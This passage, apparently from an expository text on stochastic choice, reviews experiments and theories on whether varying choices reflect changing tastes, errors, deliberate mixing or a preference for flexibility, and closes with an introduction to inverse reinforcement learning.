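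An experiment by Butler and colleagues shows how hard it is to find out why choices vary from their frequencies alone. 138 students compared a cautious bet (a 90% chance of £10 for some students and 65% for others) and a long shot (a 25% chance of £40) with two sets of alternatives. One set consisted of sure sums from £4 to £10, and the other of 10% to 25% chances of £60. Every choice came up at least three times. If each bet has its own fixed amount of noise, the noisier bet should be the same one against both sets. Instead, the students seemed less certain about the long shot than the cautious bet when the alternative was a sure sum, and less certain about the cautious bet when it was a chance of £60.

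Butler and colleagues conclude that the standard error model is wrong, but that two quite different theories fit. The size of the error may depend on which options the person is comparing, or people's taste for risk may change from one occasion to the next. A bet that resembles a sure sum is easy to compare with sure sums whatever the person's attitude to risk that day, but how it compares with a long shot depends heavily on that attitude. So although the experiment was precise enough to refute a popular error model, we can't tell from it whether the students resembled Ruth or Colin.

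### Asking three times in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva added a part to their experiment in which tastes should be less likely to change. They showed the students seven of the pairs again, each three times in a row, and told them in advance about the repetition. A mood seldom changes within a few seconds, and a student who has just worked out an answer can repeat it. Yet 71% of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once.

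The students had no reason to build up a varied collection of lotteries, because the experimenters paid them for only one randomly selected round from these parts. When asked afterwards, 79% of those who had varied their choices said, in one way or another, that they had done it on purpose. Another 12% said they had changed their minds, and nobody said it was a mistake. In some rounds, the students could also pay one token (five cents) to have a computer flip a coin between the two lotteries, and 29% did so at least once, mostly on the difficult pairs.

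Nadia might pay for a coin flip because she values mixing in itself. Agranov and Ortoleva discuss a different motive, *hedging*. Suppose someone has two attitudes to risk and isn't sure which to trust. Under one, lottery A is worth $10 and lottery B $6. Under the other, the values are reversed. If the person is cautious and values each lottery at the lower figure, both are worth $6. A coin flip between them is worth nearly $8 under either attitude, provided that utility doesn't curve much between $6 and $10, so the person prefers flipping to choosing either lottery outright.

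*Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) develops this idea into a general model, in which the mixing can be detected from how often the person chooses each option. Suppose the person can choose between lottery A and a sure $7. They always take the $7, because on the more pessimistic attitude A is worth only $6. If we add lottery B, they can mix A and B, and the mixture is worth more than $7, so they start taking A half the time. Adding an option has made A more popular, which violates regularity. Every random utility model satisfies regularity, so the violation would be good evidence that the person isn't simply following changing tastes. People who mix for other reasons don't necessarily violate regularity, and Nadia won't, because her choices follow the logit rule.

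People who mix their choices on purpose may not benefit from doing so. One student explained, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options". But only one round was paid, so mixing two lotteries couldn't give a higher expected number of tokens than always choosing the one with the higher expected number. Some students may have been hedging because they were unsure of their own attitude to risk, while others may have been following a rule about diversification that doesn't apply here. Agranov and Ortoleva mention an earlier experiment by Kfir Eliaz and Guillaume Fréchette in which many people paid to spread a prize over more possible outcomes of a draw, although this didn't change their chance of winning. If people pay for variety because of a misunderstanding, we shouldn't count that variety as a benefit.

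The experiment also depends on Agranov and Ortoleva's stated assumption that a person's utility stays fixed while the same question repeats. If utility is instead redrawn at random for every question, even a few seconds after the last one, a random utility model can also produce the varied answers. The coin is better evidence against that model, because someone who maximises expected utility at each moment should never pay for it. But it isn't decisive evidence that people want variety, since a few students said they wanted to delegate the decision, and a person who hates deciding may be just as glad to let someone else pick.

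Agranov and Ortoleva repeated the announced questions with other groups. Half of 26 students at the California Institute of Technology varied their answers on one lottery question with stakes ten times as high. Answers also varied among 34% of 47 students choosing between payments at different dates, and 42% of 57 students dividing money among themselves and two others. Agranov and Ortoleva also describe a study by Nadja Dwenger and colleagues of university admissions in Germany. Applicants had to submit several rankings of universities at the same time, and only one would count. A significant fraction submitted rankings that contradicted each other, even though they had no strategic reason to. Tastes can't easily change between two forms submitted together, so these contradictions are harder to explain as Ruth's kind of variation.

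### The dispute over deliberate mixing

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people choose to randomise when an experimenter offers them the chance, but they dispute that this explains why choices usually vary. Agranov and Ortoleva had reported from an earlier experiment that differences in utility could not account for the variation. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues object that the "hard" pairs of lotteries in that experiment were also the closest in expected value. The expected values differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard pairs and by at least 15 in the easy ones, with nothing in between, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of closeness.

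They therefore gave 103 students in Zurich 37 pairs of lotteries covering the whole range, each four times, without announcing the repeats. Nearly all the students (97%) varied at least once. But students chose the same lottery all four times in 81% of cases, and their choices varied most where the estimated utilities were closest. The large percentages in this literature often count people who varied at least once, which is a much easier condition to meet than varying most of the time.

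In the second part, the students could choose a mixture of the two lotteries in each pair by picking one of five urns, which gave one lottery a probability of 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1. If people vary their repeated choices to achieve a mixture they want, someone who picks the ¾ urn should have chosen that lottery three times out of four earlier. The urns matched the earlier frequencies in only 15% of the cases (144 of 945) in which a student picked ¼, ½ or ¾.

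That test is strict, because a person who randomises independently each time will often miss the exact proportion. Someone aiming for ½ gets exactly two out of four only 37.5% of the time. Even so, independent randomising should produce a match in about 40% of cases, far more than the observed 15%. The discrepancy is clearest among students who gave the higher-value lottery a ¾ chance. In 71% of those cases they had chosen it all four times, compared with the 32% that independent randomising would produce. So the students mixed more with an urn than in their ordinary choices. This is strong evidence against deliberate mixing as the explanation of those choices. It is weaker evidence about announced repeats, because the Zurich students had no warning and so could not plan a mixture across questions.

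The finding that people mix more when the options are close is weaker evidence of error than it may seem, because deliberate mixing can follow the same pattern. If we halve the difference in value between Nadia's drinks, she will take tea about 60% of the time instead of 70%, even though all her mixing is deliberate. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested the effect of closeness by halving all the prizes in some questions for 225 people online. The share of questions on which people chose a free coin flip rose from 4.66% to 5.48%. This supports the claim that closeness affects explicit mixing but doesn't show whether people value the mixture.

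These rates are also much lower than in Zurich, where students chose a mixture in 25% of cases. Three of the five urns there were mixtures, while the online participants could choose from two lotteries and one coin. People may mix more when most of the available answers are mixtures, so we should be cautious about treating either rate as a measure of how much they like mixing.

In a further experiment with 221 people, participants chose to pay for a coin flip only 4.5% of the time, and 165 never did. The other 56 (25%) paid at least once, close to the 29% in the original experiment. The two teams largely agree about how many people will ever pay for a flip, but they disagree about whether such an infrequent choice explains ordinary inconsistency. The newer evidence on that question is stronger.

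### Offering people their own mixtures

Adeney tests whether people still want a mixture after they have made it. He recruited 900 people in three groups. In the main group, participants used a slider to combine two lotteries in steps of a tenth. Later they could combine the mixture they had made with one of the original lotteries. Suppose someone mixed 70% A with 30% B and is then offered A and the mixture. If they made the mixture because it was the best lottery available, they should now put all the weight on it (Adeney also accepts 90%). If the 70% only expressed a leaning towards A, they should lean towards A again, because the mixture is partly B.

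Adeney attributes 14.8% of observations in the main group to a preference for mixtures and 75.7% to stochastic choice. These figures exclude skipped questions and the answers of people who put all the weight on one lottery at the start, which leaves only about 40% of the paired answers. A wider range of answers also counts as evidence for stochastic choice. Random answers would fit a preference for mixtures 18% of the time and stochastic choice 60% of the time, or 68% if we keep people's actual first answers and randomise only the later ones. The result for stochastic choice is therefore 7 to 16 percentage points better than chance, which is a real difference but a smaller one than the gap between 75.7% and 14.8% suggests.

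A third group saw a reminder that one of the lotteries on the screen would be a preferred lottery from the first part. In this group, 23.7% of the answers fitted a preference for mixtures, which is more than chance but still a minority. Some people may have failed to recognise their own mixtures without the reminder. Others may have picked the mixture to look consistent.

A bigger problem for Ruth and Colin is that Adeney's "stochastic choice" covers them both, since it includes a fixed preference with noise and a preference that really changes. In principle, the two-part design could tell these cases apart. If someone's taste for risk changes and they maximise expected utility each time, they will prefer A to the mixture exactly when they prefer A to B, so A should again get 70%. If the values are fixed and the logit rule adds noise, A should get about 56%, because the difference in value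 between A and the mixture is only 30% of the difference between A and B. But Adeney's main test accepts any answer on the correct side of 50%, so both cases would pass.

Adeney suggests that a policymaker may do better by providing the option people choose most often than a mixture. If those are the only two possible policies, that is right for both Ruth and Colin. But Ruth does better still when she can choose for herself, and Adeney's results don't rule out people like her.

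### When attention moves

*Shifting attention* is hard to classify because it can look like a mood or a mistake. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) again compared hidden and announced repeats, with 109 students in Rome and new lotteries. With hidden repeats, 34% of answers on easy pairs and 38% on hard pairs differed from the student's reference choice. With announced repeats, 20% and 27% did.

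Manghi and colleagues interpret the drop as inattention being removed and the remaining variation as deliberate. They also find that students' choices varied more when the lotteries' most noticeable features, such as the chance of winning nothing and the chance of winning the top prize, conflicted. They suggest that students shift their attention between these features and try out lotteries accordingly.

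Their explanation combines deliberate mixing with shifts in attention, which we should keep apart when we judge welfare. A student may decide to try the riskier lottery once because its top prize looks exciting. But a student's attention can also shift from the top prize to the risk of getting nothing, and that student could give different answers without deciding to mix, even when told that a question is being repeated. We would have to know whether the student would still endorse each answer after considering the prize and the risk together.

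The same question applies to drinks. If Ruth thinks about stimulation on mornings when she is tired, it matters more to her that day, and coffee is the better choice. But she might instead think about it because someone has put a poster of coffee beans above the machine, which is unrelated to what she needs. We could move the poster to see whether it affects her choice. Even if it does, the poster may only break a tie when tea and coffee are close in value for her, as the position of the cake does for Joe.

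### Indifferent, undecided or experimenting

In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) ask what we can infer about these three further causes from choice frequencies alone. Their method depends on comparing menus, because a 70/30 record from a menu of only tea and coffee is consistent with all three.

An indifferent person ranks all the options, with ties allowed, and picks at random among the best. An undecided person can't compare some of the options and picks at random among the options that nothing else on the menu beats. Suppose someone takes coffee half the time when the alternative is fresh tea and half the time when it is stale tea, but always takes fresh tea over stale. Indifference can't explain this, because a person who found coffee as good as both teas would have to find the teas equally good. A better explanation is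 that the person can't compare coffee with tea. If all three drinks are available, Ok and Tserenjigmid's conditions imply that this person will sometimes take coffee and sometimes fresh tea, but never stale tea.

Someone who *experiments* has a ranking and usually follows it, but occasionally tries something lower down. They should then choose the best option on any menu most often and worse options less often, using the same ranking for every menu. Suppose a person ranks tea first, coffee second and hot chocolate third, and takes the best available drink 90% of the time and the second best 10% of the time. They never take hot chocolate when all three are available, but take it 10% of the time from a menu of just hot chocolate and one of the others. An undecided person who sometimes picked hot chocolate over each of the others would sometimes pick it from the full menu too, so this pattern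 points to experimentation.

The three causes have different consequences for welfare. If Ruth were indifferent, losing the coffee wouldn't make her worse off. If she were undecided, we couldn't say that tea was better or worse for her. If she were experimenting, she would currently rank tea higher, but without the coffee she would lose the chance to find out whether she had ranked it too low.

Ok and Tserenjigmid stress that a person's choices can pass the test for a particular cause even when something else explains them. Someone who picks one option 99% of the time and another 1% of the time passes the test for indifference, but is far more likely to have a clear preference and rare mistakes or changes of mood. The problem is worst for the logit rule, since anyone who follows it counts as possibly indifferent between all options and also as possibly experimenting. They leave changing tastes,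 mistakes, random attention and deliberate mixing out of their study. Their method can rule out indifference, indecision or experimentation as the only cause of a person's variation, but it can't show that Ruth has moods or that Colin makes mistakes.

### From lotteries to drinks

Lottery experiments are weak evidence about why people vary what they eat, which music they play or whom they spend the evening with, because the experimenters deliberately removed the causes that probably matter most in those cases. They paid for only one round, which avoided satiation, since nobody consumes one lottery before choosing the next. They also announced the repeats and ran them a few seconds apart, which left little time for a change of mood. This design is good for studying hedging and noise, but it can't show how often people want a different drink because they had the other one yesterday. Hedging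 is also unlikely to explain why someone sees one friend on Friday and another on Saturday.

Some of the designs would work outside the laboratory, though. Every morning, the office could ask each colleague for their order three times in quick succession, with other questions in between, and fill one of the three orders at random. Ruth will ask for the drink she wants that morning all three times, so her answers will agree within each morning and differ between mornings. If Colin independently has a 30% chance of pressing the wrong button each time, his three answers will agree on only 37% of mornings (0.7³ + 0.3³). Nadia could also give mixed answers, but unlike Colin she would stand by them.

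A person who makes the same choice each time in one morning could still be making an error. If Colin misread the label when he arrived, he might press the wrong button three times. Oscar would probably accept the cigarette three times during a craving. This would show that he hadn't accepted it by accident, but not whether he was right to accept it.

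## Test whether the person wants the variation

The office could catch slips that happen independently of one another by asking for three orders in quick succession. It could learn more by finding out what people would give up to keep their choices free to vary. That information is missing from any record of *one-off choices*, which take effect at once and don't affect what the person can choose later.

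### What one-off choices leave open

Suppose another colleague, Sven, doesn't care what he drinks. Each morning he looks at the clock and takes tea if the second hand is in the first 42 seconds of the minute, and coffee otherwise. Over 100 mornings he drinks about 70 teas and 30 coffees, like the others. Unlike Ruth, he would lose nothing if the office took the coffee away.

Even the mathematics describing Ruth and Sven is the same. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver (2013) describe someone who breaks ties by drawing a utility function at random and taking whichever of the tied options it ranks highest. A random utility model also represents Ruth's moods as random draws of a utility function. The probabilities are the same, but the function drawn matters to Ruth's welfare and not to Sven's.

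A small bonus would distinguish Sven from Ruth. If the office paid one cent with every cup of tea, he would take tea every morning, while she would still take coffee on nearly 30 mornings in 100. But a cent wouldn't stop Colin's slips either, so the bonus can't separate taste from error. *Recursive Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2012) studies two rules for people who look ahead to their own later choices. Both reduce to the logit rule when nothing comes later, so one-off choices can't distinguish them. They differ in how the person values a future menu. Under one rule, the person has a preference for flexibility. Under the other, which the paper calls "error-averse", adding an undesirable option makes the menu worse.

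### Choosing the menu in advance

Strzalecki's textbook gives the example of a traveller who can pack sunglasses, a raincoat or both. Suppose the sunglasses are worth 10 in the sun, the raincoat is worth 10 in the rain, and each is worth nothing in the other weather. If the chance of sun is 60%, the sunglasses alone are worth 6 on average and the raincoat alone 4. Both together are worth 10, because the traveller can choose between them after seeing the weather. Someone who puts up with a heavier bag to have both presumably expects to want different things on different days.

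This is a *preference for flexibility*, which means wanting to keep more options open because one's later wants are uncertain. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, worked out what such a preference implies. He considers a person who ranks menus from which they will later choose one thing, and his theorem needs three conditions:

- The person can compare any two menus, and the comparisons never run in a circle.
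- A menu is at least as good as any part of it.
- If some additions don't improve a menu, they don't improve a larger menu that contains it. For example, if an umbrella adds nothing to a bag with a raincoat in it, it also adds nothing to a bag with a raincoat and sunglasses.

Kreps leaves out a stronger condition from the usual theory of choice, under which a menu is exactly as good as its best item. That condition would make it pointless to pack both things. He proves that his weaker conditions hold exactly when the person ranks menus as if by the formula

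V(A) = Σ_s max u(x, s),

where x ranges over the options on menu A and s over a list of imagined states. In each state the person has a definite utility function and takes the best option on the menu. These are *subjective states*. An outsider doesn't have to observe them, because their only role is to explain how the person ranks menus.

Ruth fits this description, since the expected-maximum formula also averages the value of the best drink in each state. Colin doesn't, because he does better with tea alone than with tea and coffee, which violates the second condition. If both foresee how their choices will vary, Ruth will pay to keep coffee available and Colin will pay to have it removed.

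Suppose the office asks them one evening, before they know the next morning's mood, how much they would pay to have coffee in the machine or to have it removed. Ruth expects 1.204 with coffee and 0.847 without, so she will pay up to the difference, 0.357, to have it. Colin expects 0.593 with coffee, because he knows about his slips, and 0.847 without, so he will pay up to 0.254 to have it removed. Sven will pay nothing either way. The office can encourage honest answers by drawing a price at random afterwards and making the deal at that price only if it is no higher than the person's stated maximum, because then nobody can gain by stating a false amount.

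This question alone doesn't separate all the colleagues. Nadia, who likes mixing, would also pay up to 0.357 to keep coffee, and Tom, who finds control tiring, would pay up to 0.336 to have it removed. The office can tell them apart by adding the imposed 70/30 coin as a third arrangement. Nadia likes the coin as much as free choice, while Ruth ranks it last. Tom prefers the coin to free choice, while Colin likes the two equally. Four people with identical records therefore give four different rankings, provided each knows why their choices vary.

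Many people probably have both moods and slips. The person in the earlier example, who wanted 45 of 60 coffees and got the other 15 by mistake, will pay to keep coffee on the menu if they foresee this and all mornings matter equally. A menu choice can show whether the person expects the wanted cups to outweigh the unwanted ones. That may be enough to decide whether to remove an option, even though the choice can't show which cups were mistakes.

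### Matching what people want available to what they take

Kreps's theorem concerns only how people rank menus, and much of the later research also leaves out what they then choose. Ahn and Sarver combine rankings with choices. They imagine someone who isn't sure whether they will want salad or steak, and so prefers a restaurant that serves both. If this person then orders steak whenever it is available, perhaps they were wrong to expect that they would sometimes want salad.

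Ahn and Sarver connect the two stages with two conditions. If adding an option makes a menu strictly better, the person must sometimes choose that option. Conversely, if the person sometimes chooses an option, and not just to break a tie, adding it must make the menu strictly better. Ahn and Sarver prove that, if each stage fits its standard model, both conditions hold exactly when one set of states, probabilities and utilities explains both the ranking of menus and the later choices. A person who meets both conditions correctly anticipates their own changing tastes.

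Ahn and Sarver exclude ties by checking whether the person still sometimes chooses the option after small changes to it and to the rest of the menu. The office could replace the coffee button with one that gives coffee 99 times in 100 and nothing otherwise. Sven would stop pressing it, because the tie would be gone. Ruth would still press it on most of her coffee mornings.

The first condition fails if someone pays to have hot chocolate available and never takes it. The person may value freedom of choice for itself, or may have expected a craving that never came. The second condition fails if someone often takes coffee but wouldn't pay anything to have it available. In Ahn and Sarver's model, this means the person overlooked some of their later tastes when choosing the menu. Colin would even pay to remove coffee, which puts him outside the model, because Ahn and Sarver assume throughout that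 a larger menu is never worse. They assume this to set aside temptation and regret.

Combining the two kinds of data also solves an earlier problem. Ruth's choices show how often she craves coffee but not how much a satisfied craving is worth. Suppose satisfying her craving is worth 1 on a tea morning and w on a coffee morning. Her record shows that she takes coffee on 30% of mornings, so adding coffee to a machine with only tea is worth 0.3w to her on average, and adding tea to a machine with only coffee is worth 0.7. If she would pay nine sevenths as much for the first change as for the second, then 0.3w is 0.9 and w is 3. Menu choices alone couldn't establish this without the record, because she would pay in the same proportion if she craved coffee on 56% of mornings and every craving mattered equally.

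Ahn and Sarver prove that this works in general. Menu rankings alone can't separate how likely a state is from how much is at stake in it, and choice frequencies alone can't show how the stakes compare between states. Together they determine both the probabilities and the stakes, up to the usual choice of unit and zero point for utility. An analyst can then say how much someone would lose if an option disappeared. The result assumes that people know the true frequencies of their own moods. Applying it also takes a lot of data, and Ahn and Sarver admit that people may learn about an overlooked taste while the analyst is collecting it.

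Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice: an Experimental Analysis*, tested the theory with paid work. Participants ranked menus of work contracts and later chose how much effort to put in under them. Forty-eight percent of participants strictly preferred flexibility, and those who would pay to include an option were more likely to use it. This is good evidence that many people foresee variation in what they will want and value being able to respond to it. Some of the other 52% may also have had varying tastes without foreseeing the variation.

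### How a choice of menu can mislead

The menu test is the strongest available because people choose between having the variation and not having it. But they base that choice on a forecast, and they may care about the menu for reasons unrelated to what they will choose from it.

If Ruth has just joined the office and doesn't expect to want coffee, she values both menus at 0.847 and won't pay to keep coffee available. But she might still miss it. Ahn and Sarver have a version of their model for such *unforeseen tastes*. The frequencies of her choices still show how likely each overlooked mood is, but nothing shows how much it matters, because she didn't foresee it when she ranked the menus. The office would have to ask her to rank them again after she had used the machine for a few months.

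Colin can make a similar mistake about his slips. If he believes he never presses the wrong button, he values both menus at 0.847 and won't pay to remove coffee, the same answer Ruth gives in her first week. If he expects to slip on only 10% of mornings, he will pay 0.085 for the removal instead of 0.254. Such underestimates seem common. The economist Yves Le Yaouanq reports an experiment on menu choice in which many people were at least partly naive about themselves. Indifference about the menu is therefore weak evidence, and the amount people would pay to remove an option may greatly understate how much they lose by having it.

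*Temptation* can produce the same answer as error. In the evening, Oscar would pay his friend to leave the cigarettes at home. That shows what he wants in the evening, but he doesn't smoke by accident, and theories of welfare differ on how much his craving should count. To distinguish temptation from slips, we can ask whether the person wants to remove an option they never take. In a model by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, an option can make people worse off even if they always resist it, because resisting takes self-control. Someone who never accepts a cigarette may therefore still want the packet out of sight, whereas Colin has no reason to remove a button he never presses.

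Adding an option that nobody takes also helps measure a dislike of long menus. The model by Fudenberg and Strzalecki subtracts κ·ln n from the value of a menu of n options, so a second option lowers the value by 0.693κ. If Ruth's κ is 0.8, this is 0.555, more than the 0.357 that coffee is worth to her. She would pay 0.198 to remove coffee, even though she wants every coffee she drinks. If the office then adds beetroot juice, which she would practically never choose, the menu's value falls by another 0.405κ, and she would pay 0.324 to remove the juice. The office can divide 0.324 by 0.405 to recover her κ of 0.8, and can then work out that she would pay 0.357 for coffee if long menus didn't bother her.

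Valuing freedom for itself skews the test in the other direction. If Ruth would pay to keep beetroot juice on the menu when she is sure she will never drink it, part of what she would pay to keep coffee may be for the freedom to choose, whatever her moods. Menu rankings alone may not reveal this, since *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* uses the same formal theory for people who are unsure what they will want and for people who value freedom of choice. We can separate the two motives only by looking at what people later choose, as Ahn and Sarver do. A person who pays for freedom still gets something they want, so the payment misleads us only about whether their tastes change.

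### Plans that people later change

If nobody can offer people a choice of menus, we might compare what they choose in advance with what they choose when the time comes. In Read and van Leeuwen's study of office snacks, 50% of participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead. When the experimenters gave them a surprise chance to change their minds, only 20% chose a healthy one. Researchers have often cited this as clear evidence of *time inconsistency*, a conflict between what people want in advance and what they want at the time.

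In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2021) point out that ordinary changes of taste can produce the same pattern. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone will like the unhealthy snack more, by 1 unit, and a 20% chance that they will have overeaten and will like the healthy snack more, by 5 units. The unhealthy snack's average advantage is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so the person should order the healthy snack in advance. A week later, they will usually want to switch. They have no internal conflict and made no mistake, because in advance they had to choose one snack for both moods.

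Strack and Taubinsky prove a result for *single-peaked* preferences, where the options lie along a line and people like them less the further they are from a favourite. If the analyst has seen the person's full ranking in advance, the only pattern that rules out a time-consistent person who maximises expected utility is a pair of options whose ranking later reverses with probability 1. With only two options, preferences are always single-peaked. So if Ruth orders tea on Sunday for the whole week and then switches to coffee on 30% of mornings, or even 99%, this doesn't show that she is time-inconsistent.

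Even a precise statistical estimate can depend almost entirely on assumptions about what people learn between the two choices. Strack and Taubinsky consider a person who plans to divide some work equally between two dates. On the first date, the person does 45% of the work, on average, and leaves the rest for the second. Economists often describe such behaviour with a present-focus factor, which is 1 for a consistent person and 0.5 for someone who counts later effort half as much as effort now. Strack and Taubinsky fit the same data with seven sets of assumptions about when the person discovers how burdensome the work will be, and for each set they use two curves for how that burden grows with the amount of work. All 14 versions fit perfectly, and their estimates of the factor range from 0.15 to 8.17.

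They also find, in data from recent studies, that stable differences between people explain only a small part of the variation in how people revise their plans. Random changes in taste or new information could explain much of the rest. This counts against treating every change of plan as a lapse, though taste changes and new information affect welfare in different ways.

One test is to ask whether people want to bind themselves in advance, but Strack and Taubinsky show that adding such decisions to the data doesn't remove the problem. Someone who refuses a binding plan may be consistent, may be in conflict with themselves without knowing it, or may know it and still need the flexibility. Strack and Taubinsky make a related criticism of menu tests, which implicitly assume that people fully understand their own future behaviour.

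In the version published in 2026, Strack and Taubinsky show that an analyst can identify time inconsistency when people can "price out" the options. The price has to be something whose value to the person doesn't change between the two choices, such as money in the distant future. Suppose that on 70 mornings in 100 Oscar would pay $2 of next year's money not to smoke, and that on the other 30 he would pay $3 to smoke. Smoking is then worth an average of 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.5 to him. If only his tastes vary, he should be willing to pay up to 50 cents the evening before to rule out smoking the next day. If he would pay $2, he may be giving his cravings no weight that evening, or he may have forgotten how often they come, so the office should ask him to predict how often he will choose to smoke before it concludes that he disagrees with himself.

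### Letting people correct their choices

An experimenter can show people what they chose and let them change it, instead of asking in advance. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this with choices between lotteries in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. Participants first read rules of rational choice, such as *transitivity* (anyone who picks A over B and B over C should also pick A over C). They said which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, with an incentive to answer truthfully. Then they made choices that could break those rules. Whenever their choices conflicted with a rule they had picked, they could change the choices, give up the rule, or leave the conflict in place.

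Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 60% of participants picked all six rules. 64.5% picked none of the control rules, which suggests that most weren't just agreeing with every rule they saw. Many participants who had broken a rule they endorsed then revised their choices to fit it, so by their own account many of these violations were mistakes. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, found something similar when 596 Cornell students made hypothetical retirement investment decisions. After the students saw where their decisions conflicted and reconsidered them, the new decisions were on average more consistent with almost all of the rules.

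For the drinks machine, the relevant rule would be "I want the same drink every morning". Colin would endorse it and correct his 30 coffees, while Ruth would reject it and leave her record unchanged. If we accept the revisions people make on reflection as a guide to what is good for them, this directly tests whether they want their choices to vary.

But the office would have to let them revise the teas as well as the coffees. Suppose someone who reconsiders a morning's drink chooses afresh, with the same 70% chance of tea. They will change 21 of the 30 coffees to tea, and an experimenter who asked only about coffees might conclude that 70% of them were mistakes. They will also change 21 of the 70 teas to coffee, so their overall record will be as varied as before. Colin would change all 30 coffees and none of the teas.

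For the same reason, the office should ask Ruth about her coffee while the cup is still full. If it asks on Wednesday about Tuesday's coffee, her mood on Wednesday may lead her to say that she would rather have had tea. The office should also let Colin answer out loud, because if he has to press a button to correct himself, he could press the wrong one again.

The procedure can also change the judgement it is meant to reveal. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes such experiments as involving some "education" or "preaching", because participants study the rules before they see their own violations. Ruth may agree that her record looks inconsistent and promise to drink only tea, just as people say they will keep a tidier desk. But if someone keeps their choices after hearing a good argument against them, that is fairly strong evidence that they want those choices.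 I would put more weight on refusals to revise than on prompted revisions, and the most weight on revisions people make without any prompting about consistency.

### Timing the choice

How long someone takes to choose is also evidence, because people usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) uses this to solve a problem with noisy choices. If someone takes tea on 70% of mornings, we can conclude that v is higher for tea only with some assumption about how ε is distributed. As we saw with cravings of unequal weight, coffee is better for Ruth on average if she prefers it by 3 on her coffee mornings and prefers tea by only 1 on the others.

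Response times can replace the assumption. Let D be the amount by which tea beats coffee on a given morning, so that D is negative when coffee is better. Its average is

E[D] = ∫ [P(D > g) − P(D < −g)] dg,

where g runs over all positive sizes. So if large margins in favour of tea are at least as common as equally large margins in favour of coffee, whatever size we pick, the average can't favour coffee. We can't observe the margins, but if larger ones lead to faster decisions, we can look at the clock instead. The condition is then that, for every cutoff, the person made at least as many tea choices as coffee choices within that time.

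Suppose that over 100 mornings someone chose tea 70 times and coffee 30 times. They made 15 of the tea choices and 4 of the coffee choices within one second, and 45 and 14 within two seconds. If tea choices also outnumber coffee choices at every other cutoff, we can conclude that v is at least as high for tea. This condition can hold even if the coffee choices are somewhat faster on average, because there are fewer of them. The share of coffee choices made by any given time can be up to 7/3 times the share of tea choices. The condition is therefore weaker than *first-order stochastic dominance*, which would require tea choices to be faster across the whole distribution.

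Ruth fails the test if she prefers coffee by 3 on her coffee mornings, because the 30 coffees come before any of the teas. But failing doesn't show that coffee is better on average. If the margin on coffee mornings were 2 instead of 3, the coffees would still come first, but tea would be better by 0.1 on average.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the standard random utility models in economics always satisfy their condition. So do the standard *drift-diffusion* models in psychology, in which a person chooses once enough evidence has built up to reach a threshold. If the noise is symmetric, response times can also reveal preferences between options the person has never compared. An analyst might learn whether someone prefers tea to coffee by timing their choices between tea and water and between coffee and water.

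The method is less useful for deciding whether someone wants their choices to vary. It recovers v and treats ε as noise, so Ruth and Colin can make the same choices in the same times. At best it shows that tea every day would be better than coffee every day.

The test also assumes that people choose faster when one option is much better, which may not hold when they make slips. If Colin presses the wrong button because he isn't looking, he may take less than half a second to choose each of his 30 coffees. He would then fail the test in the same way as someone with intense cravings for coffee, although he wants tea every morning. Ruth might choose tea quickly out of habit and pause before choosing coffee because she is checking how she feels. An analyst would conclude from her speed that she strongly prefers tea, when she is fast only because she has pressed that button many times before.

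## Learn a reward from behaviour that varies

An office that can offer its staff menus, repeat its questions and time the answers may be able to find out why their choices vary, but a machine that has to act on people's wants often has only a log of what they did. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer the reward behind people's behaviour from such a log. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and the machine finds, by trial and error, the behaviour that gets the most reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed the inverse problem in 2000 because it is hard to write down a good reward for tasks such as driving.

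Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this research and its older counterpart in economics. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps. Engineers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery. This improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Travellers don't always take the same route between the same two places, so any such method needs an explanation of why behaviour varies.

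### From a record to a reward

The analyst first assumes a rule that links reward to behaviour, such as the logit rule with β = 1. Under that rule, if tea is worth d more than coffee, the probability of choosing tea is 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

Next, the analyst calculates the probability of the record under each candidate d. This is the *likelihood* of d, and its logarithm is easier to handle because the mornings' log-probabilities can simply be added. If d is 0, each morning's choice has probability one half, so 100 mornings give a log-likelihood of −69.3. If d is 2, the model predicts 88 teas, and the 30 coffees in the record are improbable enough to lower the log-likelihood to −72.7.

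The last step is to search for the d that makes the record most probable. The slope of the log-likelihood is the number of teas in the record minus the number the model predicts. At d = 0 the model predicts 50 and the record has 70, so d should rise. At d = 2 the prediction is above 70, so d should fall. The search stops at d = 0.847, where the model predicts exactly 70 and the log-likelihood is −61.1. Rawat and Rust give the general version, in which the analyst adjusts the reward until the model's average behaviour matches the average in the data.

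Longer tasks need one more ingredient, because an action also changes what the person can do later. The full value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that comes next, V is the value of being in that state, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. The logit rule then applies to Q instead of r. For every candidate reward, the computer has to solve for Q before it can compute the likelihood, which accounts for most of the expense.

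Looking ahead also creates an ambiguity unrelated to error. A colleague with the 70/30 record may like the taste of tea better by 0.847. Or she may like the taste of coffee better by 1 but expect lost sleep to reduce her reward by 1.847. If the office switches to decaffeinated coffee, she will keep drinking tea on 70% of mornings if the first account is right, but drink coffee on 73% if the second is. Rawat and Rust report that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can settle such questions, provided we already know how the person's reward leads to their choices.

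### One likelihood, several explanations

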